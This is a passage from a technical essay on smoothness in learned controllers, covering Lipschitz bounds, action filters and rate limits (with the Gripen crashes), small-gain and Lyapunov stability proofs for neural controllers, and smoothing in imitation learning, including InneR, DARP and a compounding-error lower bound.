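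| 0.21 | 2.22 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 184 | 1.1 |

Lowering k from 2 to 0.37 makes the commands smoother and keeps the plant closer to its target. As k falls further, from 0.37 towards 0.2, the commands keep getting smoother but the state variance grows without limit. The policy with k = 0.21 has the smoothest commands in the table, so a smoothness score computed from the actions would rank it first, even though its state variance is five times the minimum.

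A larger k reduces the effect of constant sensor errors, such as a gyroscope's offset, throughout. A small slope keeps the immediate change in action small, but the response is so weak that the plant drifts a long way before the correction balances its growth. A low Lipschitz constant can therefore make the plant more sensitive to some sensor errors.

### Smoothing the action with a filter

An engineer can also smooth the commands after the policy has computed them. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction b of the last action:

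uₜ = b uₜ₋₁ − (1 − b)k(xₜ + εₜ).

The next step now depends on two numbers, the state and the last action. Write g = (1 − b)k and leave out the noise:

xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − g)xₜ + b uₜ₋₁
uₜ = −g xₜ + b uₜ₋₁.

The determinant of these equations is (1.2 − g)b + gb = 1.2b. If a patch of starting points is plotted with the state on one axis and the last action on the other, each step multiplies the patch's area by this factor. In a stable loop the area shrinks to zero, so 1.2b must be below 1. The determinant does not depend on the gain k, so no value of k stabilises the loop once b exceeds 0.83.

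For a plant with growth factor a, the limit is b < 1/a, so the filter's weight on old actions must decay faster than the plant diverges. Slower filters are therefore acceptable on plants that diverge slowly.

A filter below the limit still increases the state variance. With b = 0.5 and k chosen to minimise the state variance, that variance is 0.52, compared with 0.44 without a filter, and the mean squared change in action falls from about 0.4 to 0.07. Many engineers would accept that trade-off. With b = 0.8, the lowest state variance is 2.0, and the mean squared change in action falls to 0.015.

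A slow internal state has the same effect, so the closed loop can be unstable even when the policy's own memory contracts. If the policy keeps a running average hₜ = b hₜ₋₁ + (1 − b)oₜ of its observations and outputs −k hₜ, its actions obey the filter's equation. The earlier average, with b = 0.9, contracts, but on this plant 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which exceeds 1, so no constant k can stabilise the loop.

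The policy can avoid this limit if it also uses the raw reading. Likewise, a policy that observes the filter's last output can cancel the filter's effect by requesting exaggerated commands, but this also removes the smoothing.

Delay in the loop narrows the stable range of k. The range is 0.2–2.2 without delay, 0.2–1 if the policy acts on a reading one step old, and 0.2–0.57 if the reading is two steps old. With a delay of five or more steps, no k stabilises the loop. Delay lowers only the upper limit, so bounding the slope can stabilise a loop that would otherwise overreact. This is a plausible reason why Barbara and colleagues' bounded policy kept a delayed pendulum upright when an unconstrained policy could not.

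### Rate limits and the Gripen crashes

Real actuators smooth the commands too, because their speed is limited. A limit on the change in action per step is a strict form of temporal smoothness, and it can destabilise an otherwise stable loop.

With k = 0.7 and no limit on how fast the action can change, the state of the 1.2 plant halves at every step. Now suppose the action can change by at most 0.1 a step. From x = 1 with the actuator at rest, the state overshoots to −0.45 and then recovers. From x = 2, the state climbs to 3 while the action builds up. When the state crosses zero, after 13 steps, the action is still −0.9 and pushes the state away from zero. The actuator cannot reverse in time, and the state diverges. From starting points up to 0.14, the action never reaches the rate limit, so tests with small disturbances would not reveal the problem.

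Something similar happened to the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is aerodynamically unstable and depends on computer control. A prototype crashed in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed on 8 August 1993 during a display over Stockholm. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish accident report, attributes both crashes to defects in the control system.

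According to the report, the second crash began at about 300 kilometres an hour, when the pilot ended a left turn by moving the stick fully right and pushing it forward. After about 20 degrees of roll he reversed the stick, but the aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed the stick forward. The aircraft began to sway in roll and pitch. After two swings he pulled back, the aircraft stalled with its nose very high, and he ejected. He was unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries, most fairly minor.

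Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation because the pilot's corrections arrive late and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. FlightGlobal traced the lag to the flight-control software and the limited speed of the control surfaces, which together delayed the response when extreme stick movements saturated the aircraft's computers. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the manufacturer Saab, put the typical phase margin of such an aircraft at 45 degrees, meaning the loop can tolerate extra lag of one-eighth of an oscillation's cycle. A rate limiter at its limit uses up much of that margin.

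Saab's remedy also included filters. The revised software limited stick movements as the surfaces approached their maximum speed and removed the lag when the pilot quickly reversed direction. Whether a filter restores or removes stability can therefore depend on whether it was designed around the plant's limits or only to make the commands look smooth.

Lag affects learned controllers in the same way as it affected the Gripen's controller, which was not a neural network. Lag may explain why the low-pass filter in Chen, He and colleagues' humanoid simulations reduced return more than smoothness rewards or their preferred gradient penalty did, although they did not measure lag separately in that comparison.

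### The small-gain condition

A Lipschitz bound can prove stability if the plant is already stable by itself. Consider

xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + uₜ.

An action of constant size 1 can push this plant at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 from its target, so the plant's gain is 5. Let the policy be any function that outputs zero at the target and has a Lipschitz bound of γ. Then

max|x| ≤ |x₀| + 5 max|u| and max|u| ≤ γ(max|x| + max|ε|).

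Combining the two, provided that 5γ is below 1, gives

max|x| ≤ (|x₀| + 5γ max|ε|) / (1 − 5γ).

With γ = 0.1, for example, the plant never moves further than twice its starting distance plus the largest sensor error. The small-gain condition requires the gains around the loop to multiply to less than 1. It covers nonlinear policies and policies with memory whose response to input is bounded by γ, such as the recurrent equilibrium networks described earlier.

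The condition is stricter than necessary. It permits slopes up to 0.2 in either direction here, but the linear policy −kx stabilises this plant for any k between −0.2 and 1.8. A Lipschitz bound limits the size of the response but not its sign, so the condition must also cover policies that push the plant away from its target. The limit of 0.2 is exact for those policies, but nine times too strict for policies that push towards the target.

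The small-gain condition cannot show whether the closed loop is stable for the 1.2 plant. A constant action sends the state to infinity, so the plant's gain is infinite and no positive γ satisfies the condition. Tightening the Lipschitz bound does not help, because the policy needs a slope of at least 0.2 to stabilise this plant.

One way round this is to add a simple stabilising controller and have the network supply only a correction, so that u = −0.7x + π(x). The plant and the simple controller together have a factor of 0.5 and a gain of 2, so the correction may have any slope below 0.5 in magnitude. The magnitude of the total slope then stays between 0.2 and 1.2, inside the stable range. The designer must know the plant well enough to choose the 0.7.

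*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) studies policies that imitate an expert. It notes that bounding the controller's sensitivity may not be enough to make the closed loop robust, and it starts from an expert policy that already stabilises the plant. If the learned action differs from the expert's by at most δ anywhere in the region of interest, the learned policy has a Lipschitz bound of α, and sensor errors are at most ζ, then the action taken differs from the expert's action at the true state by at most δ + αζ. If this sum is small enough, the plant stays in the region and settles near the target.

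With an expert that uses k = 0.7, the 1.2 plant settles within 2(δ + αζ) of the target. The stability comes from the expert, and the Lipschitz bound α only limits the effect of noise. Lowering α too far increases δ because the policy can no longer match the expert.

Al Makdah and colleagues simulated a vehicle whose expert had a slope of 0.51. A policy with a bound of 1 copied the expert exactly, while one with a bound of 0.1 tracked its path less well but performed almost the same with noise as without it. That vehicle coasts when left alone, so a weak response makes tracking less accurate but doesn't lose control. On the 1.2 plant, a bound of 0.1 would let the state grow without limit.

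### Proving stability with a Lyapunov function

Real actuators also have limited strength, so stability depends on where the plant starts. Suppose the 1.2 plant accepts only actions between −1 and 1. At x = 5, the strongest correction gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, which only holds the plant in place. If the plant starts further out, no policy can bring it back. *Respect the unstable* (Stein, 2003) discusses unstable plants with limited actuators and notes that inadequate control systems for them have led to deaths.

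The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its target. With k = 0.7 and actions clipped to ±1, it is the interval from −5 to 5. The proof uses V(x) = x², which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step from every state inside the interval except the target. A function with these properties is called a Lyapunov function.

With several state variables, one may grow while another shrinks. For example, a drone may have to tilt further to stop drifting. V must therefore combine the variables so that its value always falls. The certified region is a set of the form V(x) < ρ, where ρ is small enough that V falls everywhere in the set. A trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because leaving would require V to rise.

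Finding V by hand is hard when the policy is a neural network, so researchers train the two together. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build V so that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its weights. Only the decrease remains to be proved. They pick a box of states around the target and repeat two steps:

- A gradient search looks for states in the box where V < ρ but V fails to fall fast enough, or where the next state leaves the box.
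- Training adjusts the policy and V to remove these counterexamples, while another term in the objective enlarges the certified region.

When the search stops finding counterexamples, a separate program called a verifier checks every state in the region. The search can test only some of the infinitely many states, so it may have missed a counterexample.

They use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain for control engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a whole box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the required property holds, it splits the box and computes new bounds on the pieces.

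The 1.2 plant with k = 0.7 shows a cruder version of the idea. For states between l and u, both positive, V is now at least l² and will next be at most (u/2)², so it is certain to decrease if u < 2l. The interval from 0.1 to 1 fails this test, but repeatedly halving the pieces that fail divides it into five that pass. Extending the proof towards zero takes more and more pieces and never reaches zero, which is one reason many methods leave a small neighbourhood of the target unproved.

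Yang and colleagues penalise the size of the network weights to lower the Lipschitz constant. This makes verification easier, because steep networks have looser bounds and need more splitting. The stability guarantee comes from the Lyapunov function V, not from this smoothness penalty.

### What verifiers have certified so far

Yang and colleagues also trained policies that observe only part of the state, and were the first to certify neural controllers of this kind. One policy receives six lidar distances and has to hold a drone, modelled in a vertical plane, at a constant height. A second network, called an observer, estimates the full state from the readings.

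Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, changed the training to minimise the verifier's own bounds on violations as well as the violations found at individual states. Training also splits the hardest parts of the box as it goes, and the verifier later starts from those pieces. The table gives the share of the box's volume that each method certified. The last column counts the pieces the verifier examined for Shi and colleagues' policies.

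| System | State dimensions | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Pieces examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% | 88% | 12 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | – | 8% | 17,940 |
| Planar drone, full state | 6 | 0.06% | 1% | 154 million |
| Planar drone, partial sensing | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 2.7 billion |

Yang and colleagues took 8.9 hours to verify the partial-sensing drone, and Shi and colleagues took 0.8 hours. The high-dimensional results look worse than they are when measured by volume. In six dimensions, a box with sides 46 per cent as long as another's has only about 1 per cent of its volume. Even so, the number of pieces grows steeply with the number of dimensions, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification may fail altogether for systems with too many dimensions.

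The choice of box can also limit the size of the certified region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, start with a small box and enlarge it during training to include the states that successful trajectories pass through. Their certified region for the cart and pole had more than 330 times the volume of Shi and colleagues'. The comparison is not exact, because Li and colleagues model the plant in continuous time and the earlier methods use discrete steps.

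Their evidence is weaker for systems with more dimensions. They proved convergence to a small set around the target for systems of up to four dimensions, and verifying the cart and pole took 21 hours. For three six-dimensional aircraft models, they relied on searches that found no counterexample, although for the planar drone they also proved that trajectories starting in one set never leave it. For a drone moving in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, they simulated more than a million trajectories, and all converged. But longer searches often found states where V did not fall, so V is not a valid certificate for that drone.

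Work from late 2026 has not removed the limit on dimensions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, tested a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. Their best results came from the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network built to stretch distances by a factor of at least μ and at most ν. V(x) therefore lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, so it can be neither flat nor arbitrarily steep. The smoothness bound here applies to the certificate, not to the policy. The proof excludes a small neighbourhood of the target, so it does not establish convergence to the target itself.

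All these proofs are about a mathematical model of the plant, which can differ greatly from the real machine. For example, one benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar drone with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof on this benchmark applies to the network, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on the approximation error.

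Another gap is that Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the starting state but assume error-free sensors after that. On the 1.2 plant with k = 0.7 and readings wrong by up to e, the next state can be as large as 0.5|x| + 0.7e, so V = x² is certain to fall only while |x| exceeds 1.4e. A proof could then show at most that the plant ends up within about 1.4e of its target, a distance that depends on k.

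## Fidelity to demonstrations and what smoothing costs

An imitation policy has to reproduce its expert's actions, including the sharp ones, so limiting its slope can make the copy worse. The limit can also improve the copy, because demonstrations are few and often noisy, and a flexible network will fit the noise along with the behaviour.

### Matching an expert under a slope limit

The trade-off can be written as a constrained fit. Given N demonstrated states xᵢ and the expert's actions uᵢ, training looks for the policy π that minimises

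(1/N) Σᵢ L(π(xᵢ), uᵢ), subject to Lip(π) ≤ α,

where L measures the mismatch between two actions, Lip(π) is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and α is a limit the designer chooses. Al Makdah and colleagues pose imitation this way, as do Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*.

Suppose the expert's action rises steadily from −1 to +1 as the input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, and stays at −1 or +1 outside that band. A policy with a limit of α = 2 can change by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 across the band, while the expert's action changes by 2. The errors at the two edges must therefore add up to at least 1.6, so at least one of them is 0.8 or more. In general, if the expert's action changes by D over a width w, the worst error is at least (D − αw)/2. If the expert's action jumps, w is zero and the worst error is at least D/2 for any α.

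The policy with the smallest maximum error here is a = 2x, clipped at ±1. It reaches full action only at x = ±0.5, so its errors cover a band five times as wide as the expert's transition. The training loss can still be small: if the demonstrations are spread evenly over inputs from −10 to 10, the mean squared error is only about 0.01. But a plant that the expert is steering towards x = 0 will spend most of its time in the band where the policy is inaccurate.

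Raising α to 10 lets the policy copy the expert exactly, but also lets its slope reach 10 where the expert's action is flat. Kwak and Hwang argue more generally that no single limit suits every region of the input, so a global limit can rule out the optimal policy.

Wu and colleagues warn that a hard limit may cause "significant interpolation errors", but they report little loss of performance in tests on simulated legged robots and a cart balancing a pole. They adapt the Liu-Lipschitz penalty described earlier to apply only while the product of the layers' bounds exceeds α. Below α, the penalty does not affect how the policy fits the expert. They accept the limit because it yields a proved bound on the reward lost to sensor errors.

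### The broadcast camera

Smooth imitation goes back to Le, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction*, who trained a policy to aim a camera at a sports match. It copied a human operator's pan angles, using noisy estimates of where the players were. In its simplest form, the policy blends a prediction with its own previous action:

aₜ = [f(xₜ, aₜ₋₁) + λaₜ₋₁] / (1 + λ),

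where x describes the players and f is any learned model. This is the running average from earlier, keeping a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the last action. If f simply predicted the operator's current angle, the camera would trail a steady pan by λ steps. In their experiments, Le and colleagues replaced the last action with a linear prediction from recent ones, which can continue a steady pan instead of resisting it.

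Their training method repeatedly runs the current policy and then retrains it on the targets

σaₜ + (1 − σ)aₜ*,

where aₜ is the policy's own action and aₜ* is the operator's. With σ near 1, the targets are smooth but inaccurate, and with σ near 0 they are accurate but hard to follow smoothly. Le and colleagues plotted both losses against σ and found that one fell as the other rose. They started with σ near 1, while the policy was still poor, and lowered it towards 0.

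Smoothing does little harm in this task, for two reasons that do not apply to a drone or a robot arm. First, viewers prefer a fluid camera to a jerky one that frames every moment perfectly, so they would not want some of the accuracy that smoothing removes. Second, the camera cannot affect the players, so a late action does not disturb their movement.

Le and colleagues smoothed successive actions, whereas Chaudhary and Ravindran (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, aimed for similar actions in nearby states, whether or not those states follow one another. One network learns a cost that separates the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns to lower that cost. Chaudhary and Ravindran penalised abrupt changes in both the cost and the policy. On simulated robots, they report smoother policies that also learned faster and earned substantially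 higher returns, so smoothing does not always reduce performance.

### When smoothing improves the fit

Smoothing can improve a fit by making it depend less on which demonstrations the expert happened to give. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, is an example. Suppose the expert's rule is a = x, but each recorded action carries independent noise with variance 1. A learner fits a = wx to n demonstrations whose inputs have a mean square of 1. The ordinary least squares estimate of w is correct on average and has variance 1/n.

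Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² to the mean squared error, which multiplies the fitted slope by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, that factor is 0.8, and the expected squared error of the slope is

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8²/n = 0.04 + 0.64/n.

The 0.04 is bias, which comes from shrinking a correct slope. The other term is variance, which the penalty has cut by 36 per cent. The penalty lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20 with 4 demonstrations, but raises it from 0.025 to 0.056 with 40. The best weight here is λ = 1/n, so designers should smooth less when they have more demonstrations.

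Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, apply this reasoning to neural networks. To the usual imitation loss they add

λ Σᵢ wᵢ ‖f(s) − f(sᵢ)‖²,

averaged over the demonstrated states s. The sum runs over the demonstrated states sᵢ nearest to s, and closer neighbours get larger weights wᵢ.

An expert's recorded actions in two neighbouring states might be 0 and 0.6. A least-squares fit with an added penalty equal to the squared difference between the fitted actions keeps their average, 0.3, but divides the difference by three, giving 0.2 and 0.4. If the expert meant 0.3 both times and the difference was a tremor, the penalty reduces the error in each state from 0.3 to 0.1. If the recorded actions were instead −1 and +1 and the expert meant both, the fit gives −0.33 and +0.33, and the penalty creates an error of 0.67 in each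 state. The penalty shrinks the difference by the same factor in both cases because it depends only on the fitted actions, not on what the expert intended.

With many states, the recorded actions can be split into patterns, each with a number μ between 0 and 2 that measures how much the pattern varies between neighbouring states. The penalty multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + λμ). With λ = 1, a gentle pattern with μ = 0.1 keeps 91 per cent of its size, and a jagged one with μ = 1.5 keeps 40 per cent. Pfeifer and colleagues also claim that the penalty uniformly bounds the policy's local slope, but they bound only an average of the squared slope, which still permits a narrow steep band.

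Their main method, DARP, builds the averaging into the policy. For each new state, it retrieves the nearest demonstrated states. For each of these neighbours, the network receives the neighbour's state, the expert's action there, and the difference between the neighbour and the new state, and outputs an action. DARP then averages these actions. The table gives average returns over 100 trials.

| Method | Hopper | Ant | Walker | Half-Cheetah |
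|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
| With neighbour penalty | 2,794 | 3,869 | 4,371 | 702 |
| DARP | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |

The penalty raised the return on three robots. On Half-Cheetah it lowered the average return, but by less than the uncertainty in the two averages. The penalty is the cleaner test of smoothing because it changes nothing else about the policy.

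DARP did better in every comparison, but smoothing is unlikely to be the only reason. On Half-Cheetah, it increased the return fivefold, while the explicit penalty did not help. When Pfeifer and colleagues removed the difference vectors in a cube-stacking task, DARP lost much of its advantage. Those vectors let the network adjust its action within a neighbourhood, which averaging alone cannot do. On a real robot that screws a leg into a small table, DARP raised the success rate from 44 to 92 per cent over 50 trials.

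### How much slope to allow

Al Makdah and colleagues combine the cost and the benefit of smoothing in one bound. Let e be the learned policy's largest error at the demonstrated states, and let α* be the expert's own Lipschitz constant. Now take a state at a distance of at most d from some demonstrated state. Between the two states, the learned action can change by at most αd and the expert's by at most α*d, so the error at the new state is at most

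e + (α + α*)d.

Tightening the limit raises e, while loosening it raises αd. In the earlier example, where the expert's slope is 10, suppose every state lies within 0.02 of a demonstration. With α = 2, the bound is 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. With α = 10, the policy can match the expert at every demonstrated state, and the bound falls to 0.4. With α = 50, the match is just as good, but the bound rises to 1.2 because the policy could swing widely between demonstrations. More demonstrations shrink d, which makes a loose limit less risky.

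A small action error matters only through its effect on the plant. Al Makdah and colleagues therefore assume that the expert minimises some running cost, and they measure two quantities. The first, regret, is the most by which the learned policy's cost can exceed the expert's when the sensors are perfect. The second is the most that sensor errors can add to the learned policy's cost. They prove that regret is at most a constant times the largest action error, plus a term in the square of that error. They also prove a bound on the second quantity that shrinks as α does.

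With unlimited demonstrations, lowering α below the expert's slope makes the copy less exact, so the bound on regret rises while the bound on noise damage falls. Raising α above the expert's slope has no effect, because the policy already copies the expert. A simulated two-wheeled robot, whose expert had a slope of 16.65, behaved like the vehicle described earlier. Sensor errors degraded the path of a policy with a limit of 50, which copied the expert exactly, but hardly changed the less accurate path of a policy with a limit of 0.5.

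Al Makdah and colleagues call the trade-off only a potential one, and two upper bounds that move in opposite directions do not prove that the quantities they bound must do the same. On the 1.2 plant from the previous section, for example, a constant sensor error shifts the resting point further as the policy's slope falls, so a copy flatter than its expert is both less faithful and more sensitive to that error.

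The bounds also require a small action error throughout the region where the plant operates. The lower bound on smooth imitators in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a close fit to the demonstrations does not guarantee that the plant will stay near them.

### The banana and the coffee machine

In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object to uniform smoothing. Their example is a robot arm that learns to close a coffee machine while a banana lies nearby. The arm should carry on as before if someone moves the banana, but it must follow the machine if someone moves that. A penalty on the size of the policy Jacobian weakens the arm's response to both objects.

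Their alternative, InneR, penalises inconsistency instead of size. If a policy has more inputs (n) than actions (m), then at every state there are at least n − m independent input directions in which a small change leaves the action unchanged, to a first approximation. These directions span the null space of the Jacobian J. In an ordinary cloned policy, the null space can rotate from one state to the next, so the policy may react to the banana at one moment and not at another.

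Suppose the inputs are the positions of the machine and the banana, and the policy has one action. At two similar states, its Jacobians are

J₁ = [1 0.3] and J₂ = [1 −0.3].

The policy follows the machine at both states, but moving the banana raises the action at one and lowers it at the other. For an input change Δ, the squared change in action is ΔᵀAΔ, where A = JᵀJ. Averaging A over the two states cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves 1 and 0.09 on the diagonal. These are the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix, and they give the average squared response to the machine and to the banana, respectively.

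A zero eigenvalue in the average would mean that the action is insensitive to the same input direction at both states. Each A has a zero eigenvalue by itself, since one action cannot respond independently to two inputs. The difference between the insensitive directions at the two states appears only in the average.

InneR penalises the share of the total that lies in the n − m smallest eigenvalues, here 0.09/1.09, or about 8 per cent. Removing the response to the banana reduces this share to zero without changing the response to the machine, while halving both responses leaves the share at 8 per cent. A standard penalty on the sum of squared slopes would fall by three-quarters if both responses halved, and most of that reduction would come from responding less to the machine.

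During each update, InneR treats the total as a fixed number. Otherwise, training could lower the share by exaggerating the response to the machine.

The penalty favours a Jacobian whose null space is the same across states, even if the policy responds to irrelevant inputs. If the Jacobian were [1 0.3] at both states, the null spaces would match and the penalty would be zero, but the policy would still react to the banana. The policy has to learn from the demonstrations that the banana does not matter.

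The relevant inputs can also change during a task. A robot stacking one block on another first needs the position of the block it will pick up, and later the position of the block underneath. At every update, InneR therefore groups each state anew with the seven others in the training batch whose null spaces are most similar to its own, and penalises each group separately.

For policies that output a probability distribution, InneR replaces A with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes in each input direction. InneR penalises only the smallest eigenvalues of this matrix, whereas the gradient penalty used earlier for humanoid walking is proportional to the sum of all of them.

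### Simulated tests of selective smoothing

Christie and colleagues first tested InneR on a task in which a point moves towards a goal in four dimensions. The policy received the positions of the point and the goal, plus up to 24 irrelevant numbers. They compared InneR with plain cloning and with two penalties on the Jacobian. The first penalty was the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. The second was the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which pushes weak responses towards zero more strongly than the first.

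With 100 demonstrations, plain cloning finished 0.5 units from the goal when there were no irrelevant inputs and 7.4 units away when there were 24. InneR finished 0.2 and 0.9 units away in the same two cases. Both norm penalties did worse than plain cloning at every input size. They shrank the Jacobian as intended, but the policy's remaining responses became less consistent between states.

In another test, the irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal during training but no correlation at test time. InneR cut the final error from 7.0 to 3.2, while both norm penalties raised it.

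The pattern was similar when a simulated drone had to land on a target. In one version, Christie and colleagues scrambled the inputs so that every number mixed relevant and irrelevant information. The drone landed 76.8 per cent of the time with plain cloning and 86.4 per cent with InneR, but only 7.5 and 5.2 per cent with the two norm penalties. But InneR did not always help. With a different type of policy and three other drones in view, the drone landed 80.9 per cent of the time with InneR and 82.2 per cent with plain cloning.

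A norm penalty with zero weight is plain cloning, so these failures also depend on the chosen weights. Christie and colleagues tried weights across several orders of magnitude on the point task and found that larger ones only increased the error, which is good evidence that no amount of uniform shrinking would have helped there. This does not contradict Pfeifer and colleagues' gains, because their penalty compares actions between states the expert visited, while a Jacobian penalty penalises sensitivity in every input direction, including those the demonstrations don't cover.

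### Results on a real arm

The real arm had to close the lid of a coffee maker, stack two cubes and push a pot into a marked area. A camera system tracked the objects, and the policy received their positions and orientations. In half of the trials in the table, the inputs also included those of an apple, an orange and a banana. Each figure averages the three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

| Success rate | Plain cloning | Nuclear-norm penalty | InneR |
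|---|---|---|---|
| No fruit | 73% | 25% | 75% |
| Three pieces of fruit | 18% | 18% | 57% |

InneR tripled success when the distractor fruit was present and made almost no difference when it was absent. The norm penalty gave no advantage with the fruit present and lowered success by 48 percentage points without it.

The training data may have made the fruit unusually distracting. People recorded only 25 to 50 demonstrations per task, and the team added copies that rotated or mirrored the arm and all the objects together. The copies kept the fruit at the same distances from the task objects, so they gave the network little new evidence that the fruit was irrelevant. A designer who knew which objects mattered could also leave the others out of the inputs. InneR is useful when the designer doesn't know which objects matter, or when the relevant objects change during the task.

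Christie and colleagues then measured how far the commanded gripper position moved when an object shifted by 1 centimetre. Compared with plain cloning, InneR reduced the response to the fruit by 15 to 19 per cent and kept the response to the task objects within 13 per cent. In closing and stacking, the norm penalty cut both responses to between 29 and 39 per cent of their size under plain cloning. The weaker response to the task objects is the loss of useful sensitivity predicted in the objection. The change under InneR is small compared with the threefold rise in success, so average sensitivity probably reflects only part of the improvement.

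Uniform smoothing did help in one test. Christie and colleagues added random errors to all the object positions while the arm closed the coffee maker with the fruit present. They ran ten trials at each error level.

| Added error (standard deviation) | Plain cloning | Nuclear-norm penalty | InneR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 1.5 mm | 10% | 30% | 40% |

At 2 millimetres, both regularised policies failed. They differed by only one success in a small number of trials, but both did better than plain cloning. Ignoring the banana does not correct an error in the measured position of the coffee machine. Only responding less strongly to that position, or filtering it, can reduce the error's effect on the action.

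InneR also made training five to six and a half times slower in a test with 16 inputs, and the slowdown grows with the number of inputs. Christie and colleagues have not tried it on policies that take camera images as input, which contain far more irrelevant detail than a list of object positions.

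## Why a smooth imitator can still drift from its demonstrator

A policy can match its demonstrations almost perfectly and still drift away from them once it controls the plant. Each small mistake moves the plant to a state slightly off the demonstrated path, where the next mistake may be larger. Researchers call this compounding error.

### A slope the demonstrations never show

Let x be a plant's distance from the path its expert follows, and suppose that

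xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ.

The expert uses u = −0.4x, which halves any deviation at each step. But if the expert starts on the path and stays there, every recorded pair is x = 0, u = 0. The policy u = kx fits these data equally well for any k.

Suppose training produces k = 0.2. The policy's error on the demonstrations is zero, and its Lipschitz constant is half the expert's. In the closed loop, however, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.117 after 50 steps. With no control, only 0.5 per cent of the initial deviation would remain.

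If the policy also makes a new action error of 0.001 at every step, the deviation reaches about 1.16 after 50 steps. With the expert's slope, the same errors would never move the plant more than 0.002 off the path.

A tighter smoothness bound would solve the problem here, because this plant is stable by itself and any slope smaller than 0.1 in magnitude meets the small-gain condition. But in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that smoothness does not guarantee safety, even on a stable plant, when the imitator must also match its expert.

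### The 2025 lower bound

The theorem concerns plants that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control, so the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially. The expert's policy is deterministic and smooth, where smooth means that its slope is at most L and changes at a rate of at most M.

Training uses n demonstrations of H steps each. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which some algorithm always achieves a training error of about ε, which shrinks as n grows. But for any algorithm that returns smooth policies, at least one task in the family has an expected execution error (the extra cost when the policy runs) of at least a constant times

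min(1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(ML²)).

L and M now describe the imitator. The first term grows by 5 per cent with each step of the task, or 131-fold over 100 steps, and the second term caps this growth.

The theorem has four main premises:

- The training algorithm does not know how the plant responds to actions. If it did, it could consider only policies that stabilise the plant.
- It has only the recorded demonstrations, and cannot try policies on the plant or ask the expert for more.
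- The demonstrations cover a narrow set of states.
- The imitator's action is a smooth function of the current state, plus, at most, random noise that does not depend on the state.

The last premise restricts the finished policy, not the training method, so the theorem covers both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and a known reward.

### Two plants that produce the same data

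The proof uses two plants that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two actions, u and v. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the plants and their experts are as follows.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
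| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, a positive x drives y negative, and y then pulls x back.

Now suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, so x stays at zero, y shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step, and the recordings are identical.

An imitator that matches them near the path has the form u = ax − 0.6y and v = bx, where the data do not determine a or b. Each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a on plant A and by a − 0.9 on plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the magnitude of x grow by 15 per cent a step on either plant, which is more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

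The action −0.6y destabilises plant A because it cancels the pull that kept x from drifting. The expert compensates with −1.4x, but that correction never appears in the data. Taking no action would be stable on both plants but would not reproduce the demonstrated −0.6y.

An algorithm could learn −0.6y exactly from noise-free recordings, so the full proof also needs something to push x away from zero. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert follows a complicated function that training can learn only approximately. The imitator's first action there leaves x off zero by about ε, and this error then grows.

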